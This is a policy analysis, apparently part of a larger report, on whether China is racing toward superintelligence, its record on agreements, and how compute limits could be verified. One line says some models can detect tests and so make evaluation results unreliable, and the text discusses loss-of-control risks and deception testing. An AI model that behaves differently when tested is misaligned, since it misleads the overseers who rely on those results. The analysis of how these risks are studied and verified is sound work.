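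Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the start and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. So a Chinese company could build a superintelligence even if the government mainly wants smarter factories.

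The state has also spent heavily on chips. One national fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Eric Harwit wrote in China-US Focus in August 2025 that state investment had given China dominance in older kinds of chips, though its companies still depended on American chips for AI.

In November 2026, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy with an American licence, because China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". A government sprinting to build superintelligence within two or three years would probably buy every good chip it could get. One that expected a long contest, or cared most about not depending on American suppliers, would accept worse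 chips for now. The low orders are probably the best evidence against an all-out sprint. But the account comes from an American official defending his government's policy, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad.

Hawks see the same drive for self-sufficiency as a bid for control. Chhabra told the Senate that the Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" through a policy called dual circulation, which aims to end China's dependence on foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. That fits the chip programme well, but a government could want this kind of dominance without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Jeffrey Ding goes further in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, and accuses Anthropic, Chhabra's employer, of treating its beliefs about the contest as articles of faith.

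The public evidence suggests that China's government is competing hard to spread AI and make its own chips, and that some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence. This could change quickly, because Beijing could order companies to pool their chips. For now, a limit on the most advanced training runs would disrupt the government's plans less than if those plans depended entirely on superintelligence. A limit on all AI chips would disrupt them much more, because AI Plus also depends on those chips.

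### Whether it fears losing control

On 14 September 2026, the day China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call to slow down, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a warning much like his. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself recursively. The framework calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control, and preventing loss of control is one of its five governing principles. 新京报's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that the committee wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

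The same text is nonbinding guidance that calls innovation the first priority. In a 2025 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment noted that the previous version was also not binding but could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* found that the regulator was in no hurry to make new binding law. China's strict rules often address more familiar harms. For example, China bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains, while the standards committee has addressed the risks of autonomous agents in a 90-page report.

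Senior Chinese scientists have been more direct. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports his speech and the Shanghai Consensus, in which leading Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines. It is hard to tell how much these scientists influence policy. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes a new Chinese safety body that brings together leading experts but faces obstacles to gaining influence. AI Safety in China reports that later in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

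Official concern seems to have grown since then. In February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, described the change as the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far. The newsletter also reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. But in May, Concordia AI found that Chinese and foreign developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

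Chinese officials may also mean something different by "control". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the Party has long treated threats to its rule as a security matter. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" at the September summit. He could have had in mind a runaway superintelligence, a chatbot that criticises the Party, or both. The ambiguity matters less than it might seem, because the Party wants to control everything and so has good reason to fear a runaway superintelligence.

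Beijing, like Washington, probably takes the risk seriously as a possibility but has not yet shown that it would give up much to reduce it.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Chinese officials responded more to the chip restrictions Amodei called for in his September essay than to the slowdown he proposed alongside them. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "confrontation and vicious competition" and said that everyone should work together on AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay was a private citizen's blog post.

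The state-run newspaper Global Times cited three researchers to explain the objection. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits the world needs China's cooperation to slow AI down, but wants to slow China first and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

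Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei's supporters can answer that chip controls give China a reason to negotiate. The invented two-state game shows when this would work. In its less dangerous case, a race that China has an even chance of winning is worth an expected 38.5 to it, so it should accept a slowdown only if the outcome, barring a catastrophe, is worth at least 41. If chip controls cut its chance of winning to 30%, racing is worth only about 26, and China should accept an outcome worth 27. The controls would therefore let the United States get an agreement on terms that are worse for China. But defeat is worth only 10 in the game, so China should still refuse a deal that merely makes its defeat slower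 and safer, which is how Chinese critics read Amodei's offer.

The Cold War shows that countries can contain a rival and still cooperate with it. Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after it collapsed, yet the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles. But those limits left the two sides roughly equal, and the Soviet Union could build missiles without Western parts. Export controls on AI restrict the same technology that a treaty would have to limit, so the two governments would find it much harder to discuss the controls and a treaty separately.

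Recent diplomacy supports the same conclusion. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, including on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The two leaders still agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. This shows that China will accept limits that require little sacrifice while Washington restricts its access to chips, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would slow down. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls out of the talks and having the two sides only exchange technical advice. That is sensible for modest cooperation, but nobody could negotiate a long slowdown that way.

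The order and the terms therefore matter a lot for strategies that combine containment with cooperation. The entente strategy can contain China first because negotiation from strength is meant to come later. Pacing can begin without China, but its third step needs an answer to Lee's question. One answer might be to relax particular controls in return for limits that inspectors could check, though Amodei has not proposed this. Plan A comes closest to meeting the Chinese objection because it would let China's stock of chips grow under inspection.

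### China's record with agreements

China has joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but neither it nor the United States has ratified it. China has announced no test since signing, though American officials have accused it of small secret ones, which it denies. Its early record on missile exports was poor. In the 1990s it promised to follow an international agreement restricting them, but the US government concluded that it had sold missile technology to Pakistan anyway.

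China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. It argues that the United States and Russia, which have far more, must cut theirs first. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by 2024. This may be the most useful precedent for AI, because China is also behind in chips and would probably refuse a limit that kept it behind.

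Beijing has also suspended talks on other subjects to punish Washington over Taiwan. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited the island, and nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that China treated the 2024 AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship. If it still sees AI talks that way, a quarrel over Taiwan could stop work on AI safety.

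Its trade record is mixed too. In a deal signed in January 2020, China promised to increase its purchases of American exports by a total of $200 billion above 2017 levels over two years. It bought less than 60% of all the American exports it had promised to buy, partly because the pandemic began just as the deal took effect. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. In September 2026, well into a trade truce, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", the Associated Press reported.

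Two other cases resemble AI more closely, because the violations were easy to hide:

- In 2015, Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The hacking fell for a while and then, according to American officials, resumed.
- From about 2013, somebody in eastern China was producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer and that an international treaty bans. Scientists traced it using air monitors in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

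Outsiders could measure the gas, and the government had little to gain from it, whereas the hacking was valuable and it was hard to prove who was behind it. An AI limit would resemble the hacking case unless inspectors could make violations as easy to detect as the gas was.

None of these comparisons is close. A country that cheats on a trade deal gains some money, and its partner can retaliate next year, whereas cheating on a limit on superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage or make it lose control of what it built. The sample is also biased, because governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep easily. China's record suggests that it keeps limits that it can tolerate and others can check, and resists limits that would keep it in second place. Most great powers behave this way, so the record is a reason to insist on good inspections and reasonably equal terms,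 but not much of a reason to refuse to negotiate.

### What Beijing might ask about the United States

A Chinese official could ask Washington the same three questions, including whether the United States is trying to build superintelligence first. Its leading companies are, and Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The morning after Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI, who soon co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports.

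Washington may not take loss of control seriously. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. A former Biden official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coolly to American proposals for AI talks but later became receptive, whereas the new Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely. When Trump said in May 2026 that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* observed that no such standard exists. In September he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". The voluntary Accord that AI companies signed a few days later is a small step towards caution.

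The American record on keeping agreements is no better than China's, though the failures are of a different kind. The United States has left treaties openly:

- It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.
- It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.
- It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.
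- It left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.
- It has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

Even policies that the US government controls alone can change quickly. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and by July it had decided to allow them. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see a trend behind such changes, with each of the last three administrations widening the technology contest with China. To Beijing, American policy can therefore look consistently hostile, with details that can't be relied on.

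Elections make long commitments harder to keep. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that senior American officials turn over every four years, and warns that agreements between leaders produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can follow up on them. An agreement signed in late 2026 and meant to last until 2040 would have to survive three presidential elections. If each election brought a 20% chance of withdrawal, the agreement would have about a 51% chance of lasting. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a president's personal promise, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

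China has no such elections, but that makes it only somewhat more predictable. Xi is in his seventies and has no obvious successor. China also has no free press or independent courts that could expose a secret project, whereas in the United States employees and journalists probably would expose one. An American withdrawal would also come with some warning, and a rival can respond to an open withdrawal much more safely than to hidden cheating. American hawks can fairly point this out, but a Chinese leader could still give up years of progress for a deal that the next president cancels.

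### What would change the analysts' minds

Several analysts agree on most of these facts but disagree about what China will do. Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects its current rivalry with Washington and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) doubts that the two leaders will slow AI development but advises against ruling it out.

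In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Leavy argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that China already leads in open models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. This is a good point about markets, but it weakens the claim that China is racing towards superintelligence, because a government close to a decisive secret advantage would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best work.

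Chinese scholars disagree among themselves too. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit. Xiao (2026) worries in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a security problem, whether or not the evidence supports that view. Xiao was responding to the congressional report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*.

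More statements from either government should not change many minds, because a government would make them whether or not it was sincere. Suppose a hawk thinks there is a 20% chance that China would keep a limit, and an optimist thinks 60%. If a sincere government is 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to give a friendly speech, hearing one raises these estimates to 23% and 64%. A sacrifice that a sincere government is three times as likely to make raises them to 43% and 82%. In the more dangerous case of the two-state game, a state without inspections had to be 77% sure of its rival before going Slow. One such sacrifice would be enough for the optimist to reach that level, but the hawk would need to see three.

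The table suggests some acts that would be costly enough to matter.

| Who | Would become more hopeful if | Would become less hopeful if |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht and Singer | Beijing restricted its own companies after a serious incident | Beijing had such an incident and hid it or carried on as before |
| Atlantic Council | The two governments agreed which incidents to report, and then reported one | The channel stayed silent during an incident |
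| Hawks such as Leavy and Chhabra | China stopped a frontier training run for safety reasons, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre | China pooled its companies' chips in a secret state project and stopped releasing open models |
| Chinese critics such as Xiao | Washington offered to relax some chip controls in return for checked limits, or bound its own companies by law first | Washington used a joint slowdown to tighten the controls further |

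Some of these acts would be easy to misread. China could stop releasing open models because it had begun a secret race, or because it had decided that they were too dangerous for anyone to download. Beijing could see an American law that slowed American companies as a sign of good faith, or as a pause to fix security before racing again. Each government would learn more if the other announced its acts beforehand, explained the reasons for them, and let somebody check.

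## Whether limits on AI development can be verified

If each government could see what the other was doing with AI, they would have to rely much less on trust. Verifying a limit on AI development means checking where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether research continues in secret.

Most proposals start with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify because frontier AI requires it, and governments can control where the hardware goes or change how it works. In a detailed survey of the methods, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the job into checking that owners describe their declared uses of chips accurately and that there are no undeclared uses. They think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification.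 Three are technical (security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies).

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Finding the chips

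Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so verification would naturally start with their production and sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead governments to the rest.

Smuggling shows how those records can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to help find these chips, so the records should work better than they do now. But the 98.5% figure is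 a forecast, and nobody has yet tried such a search.

Outsiders are better at estimating a country's total computing power than at finding particular chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates. One added up the chips that China had obtained by every route, and the other worked backwards from the computing its models need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That total is useful for judging how far behind China is, but an inspector needs to know where the chips are.

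Satellite images and electricity data can help verify limits if the site is large. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of cooling and other equipment is included, so 500,000 of them would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a small nuclear reactor produces. A site with 10,000 would draw 14 megawatts and be easy to mistake for a factory, and 16 would draw about as much as a few electric heaters on each floor of an office building. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification because the images are less robust.

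Inspectors can visit a site and count the hardware, but they can be fooled. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025, Allen described how smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Surprise visits would make this harder, as would checking each chip's identity electronically.

### Checking what the chips are doing

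It is easy to check that a data centre is switched off, but checking what a running one is doing takes equipment that isn't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. The main drawback of immature verification may therefore be that governments have to ban much more than they want to.

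The most precise method is to build the checks into the chips. Security features can make a chip block unapproved software or keep a log of its work that the owner can't alter. Some of these features are already common because they also protect customers from hackers. But each government would have to trust the company that made the chip, and China and the United States each have good reason to distrust the other's chips. Older chips with poor security might also need replacing.

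Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices that inspectors can add to existing chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that works roughly like this:

1. A tap copies the data passing between chips and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so that the owner can't change the record later.
2. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
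3. Computers with no outside connection repeat the recorded work and compare the results.
4. A simple, heavily secured device controls what the inspectors learn, which protects the owner's models and code.

Random sampling reduces the number of records that inspectors need to check. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1% are false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance, however big the data centre is. If a cheater falsifies only 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. This approach also lets each side use equipment that it trusts, whether or not the other side does, hence the title of the paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

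The taps are still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a testbed by another developer, Lucid, that red teams have attacked. Neither firm is a neutral judge of its own technology. A rack also holds only a few dozen such chips, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands.

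Electricity sensors are a less intrusive way to detect training, which draws power in a different pattern from ordinary use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to permitted activity, meaning an idle chip or one doing inference (running a finished model), and it raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson used five different tricks to disguise them. When training alternated with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

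That is a very good result for a laboratory test, but the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. A more serious problem is that an owner who secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning can cause the monitor to treat training as normal. It may then miss later training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the learning stage very closely.

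Kimpson's test separates inference from training, and Plan A would start with the same distinction. Monitored chips would at first run only approved models, and verified training would come later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on this order. Verifying that nobody trains at all is technically easier than verifying that training stays within limits, but limits would let some training continue. If researchers develop only the easier tools, a full halt to training may be the only agreement governments can verify.

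A data centre could also pass a test for forbidden training while running models that design the next one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that checking only totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the share of compute that goes to training, is too coarse to rule out secret development. Inspectors would need to see at least a sample of what the models were asked to do, which companies and their customers would like much less than disclosing totals.

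Audits of American companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic compute audit is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than its allowance. The cap would still cut research a great deal, so the audit could be good enough for a first slowdown even if it is too imprecise for a close race.

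### Finding research that needs few chips

The technical methods work best on large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their survey to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A researcher with a new idea may need only a whiteboard and a small experiment, which satellites can't detect.

People who know about a violation might report it. Whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If a secret project employs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, somebody almost certainly will. If the government cuts that chance to 0.1% by picking loyal staff and watching them, the project has about a 61% chance of going unreported that year. A whistleblower in China would also run far greater risks than one in California.

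Interviews have a similar weakness, because they depend on people being unable to lie well. Spying is the only one of these methods that a government can use without an agreement, because it doesn't need the host's permission. But the evidence is hard to share. To convince others that a secret laboratory exists, a government may have to reveal how it found the laboratory, and it may lose the source by doing so.

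Weak methods are more useful in combination. If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. They aren't fully independent, since a government that frightens its staff can both silence whistleblowers and spoil interviews. Without those two layers, the other four would have a 76% chance. That would still deter cheating in the invented two-state game, where cheating was worthwhile only if it had more than a 67% chance of going unnoticed until the race was over. Real governments would probably want more assurance, especially if they thought they could lose everything by missing one violation.

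### How far a hidden project could get

Plan A assumes that a covert project might have about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. The covert project would therefore have about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else had before the deal.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with the tracing estimate. If 1.5% of the compute were missing, it would amount to 3 million H100-equivalents, six times the covert project's 500,000. Both figures could be right if most of the missing chips are old or scattered among many owners. But smugglers had probably moved more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so a hidden stock of that size is quite plausible, and a larger one is conceivable.

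Half a million H100s could do a training run of 10^26 operations in under three days, so the project could easily train a model on the scale of today's best. Plan A predicts that it would still progress slowly, because AI research also takes a huge number of experiments, and the project would be far behind on those.

The research formula that Tadepalli used gives a rough idea of how slowly a hidden project would move. With 0.5% of the compute and as much research labour as the rest of the world, it would move at about 9% of the pre-deal speed. It couldn't have that much labour, though, because AIs do much of the work and need chips too. If labour shrank in proportion to compute, the speed would be 0.5%. Ten years of hidden work would then produce between about three weeks and eleven months of progress at the old rate. The formula wasn't meant for such extreme cases, but the range shows why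 the assumptions matter. In Plan A's timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, so eleven months of progress from 2029 could bring the project most of the way to superintelligence.

The project could also use whatever leaked from Plan A's open research, and a new method that made AI much cheaper to train would help it immediately.

In the story, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. How reasonable that confidence is depends on how good they are at finding one. If inspectors and spies had a 25% chance of finding a project each year, it would have about a 4% chance of staying hidden for eleven years. If they had a 10% chance each year, it would have a 31% chance. The worst case the authors work through is a Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, where the electricity need never appear on the public grid, and they think it would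 probably fail. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

False alarms matter as well as missed projects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert project, and a monitoring system would detect a project 90% of the time but would also raise an alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the system raises an alarm, the chance that the rival has a project is about 67%. That is high enough to justify demanding an inspection, but not a missile strike. A country relying on MAIM faces the same problem with less information, because it may have no right to inspect.

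### Why a fixed compute limit wears out

A limit on training compute is attractive because operations are much easier to measure than intelligence. But as methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations two years from now would match one trained with 3.6 × 10^27 today.

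If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at 10^26 has to fall to 10^26/g^t after t years to hold capability constant. MIRI's treaty draft cites the threefold rate in the table. The slowest rate is an invented figure for a world that has stopped most AI research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time for the limit to fall tenfold |
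|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 68 months |

If the sixfold rate continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the treaty's limit of 10^24 in about two and a half years. In a little over five years it would take 10^22, and the treaty would let anyone train it at home on a small unregistered group of chips. A trend this steep may not last, and some of the gain comes from techniques that work only at large scale, but even the slower rates would eventually lead to the same result.

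Some compute limits may already be out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released that year, some of which advanced the frontier. President Biden's cancelled order on AI safety used 10^26 as its reporting threshold, and California's law on frontier AI also uses that number. A treaty that copied it could miss some of the best models in the world. Kaplan also said that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's training compute, so a rival that judged the danger from the size of a training run would probably misjudge it.

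Much lower limits would still work despite this. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still be 50 times over the limit of 10^24 that MIRI proposes. But Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, people will be able to train more capable models within that limit than they can now, potentially much more capable.

A halt in research would slow the erosion, as the last row of the table shows, though companies would still have unpublished methods to apply. Secret research, however, is the hardest thing to detect. Inspectors can count chips fairly well, but the count remains useful only while research is also held back, and inspectors can't monitor research well.

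A cap on the total compute a country uses for AI research would stay effective longer than a limit on each model, because it slows the discovery of new methods as well as training, though it would still need tightening over time. Governments could also test models directly and limit their capabilities, but the agreement would then depend on tests that some models can detect, which could make the results unreliable.

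### Could embedded evaluators check on a rival government?

Amodei wants evaluators embedded at every frontier company. They would know more than any visiting inspector, which makes using them to verify limits between countries appealing too.

Evaluators with enough access to be useful to their own government would alarm a foreign one. Neither the US nor China would let the other's inspectors read its companies' code and attend their meetings. China also has little reason to trust an American evaluator's word that an American company is developing AI slowly, because the US government could put pressure on the evaluator or move the work somewhere else.

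Cold War missile inspections are a more modest model. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Utah. They monitored what left the gates but had no general right to move around inside. For AI, foreign inspectors might similarly guard the taps and sensors at a data centre and see only whether the checks passed.

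Domestic evaluators could still help by making sure that companies keep complete records from the start. Foreign inspectors could later test a random sample of those records. Domestic evaluators are also well placed to notice that senior researchers have stopped coming to work, which might be the first sign of a secret project elsewhere. Noticing this would help only if they were free to report it abroad, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

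### How much checking each strategy needs

| Strategy | What somebody has to check | How feasible this was in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entente | How far behind China is, and where restricted chips end up | Feasible but rough, using sales records, public tests and spies |
| Pacing | How American companies use their compute | Partly feasible, since basic audits are too easy to cheat |
| MAIM | Whether a rival is starting a bid for dominance | Poor without inspections, because spies may misjudge what a model can do |
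| Cooperation on safety | Whether incident reports are honest | Hard to check, but small exchanges can go ahead anyway |
| Conditional pause | For a short freeze, whether large data centres are off; for MIRI's treaty, also hidden chips and research | Good for a short freeze, much weaker for a long treaty |
| Plan A | Nearly all of this, while chips multiply and models improve | Not yet feasible; Plan A's authors think the monitoring technology needs one to two years |

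Strict limits can be easier to check than moderate ones. A freeze that turns off every large data centre needs little new technology but would be enormously expensive. Plan A keeps most of AI's benefits but needs the best monitoring. Lifland argues that nearly every version of pacing short of switching off the chips needs verified accounts of how companies use them, even though pacing seems undemanding because it starts domestically.

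Some limits on AI may be impossible to verify for political reasons, even with better technology. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An army will not let a rival inspect the inside of its drones. An agreement could therefore cover the training of the most powerful models but leave much of the military competition unrestricted.

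Harack also expects early research to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government help build a fully verifiable data centre, pay people to develop verification tools, and have its intelligence agencies learn to monitor foreign compute without anyone's permission. Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) together, so there is some interest on both sides. A demonstration site that each government's best hackers had tried and failed to cheat would be much better evidence than any of the estimates so far.
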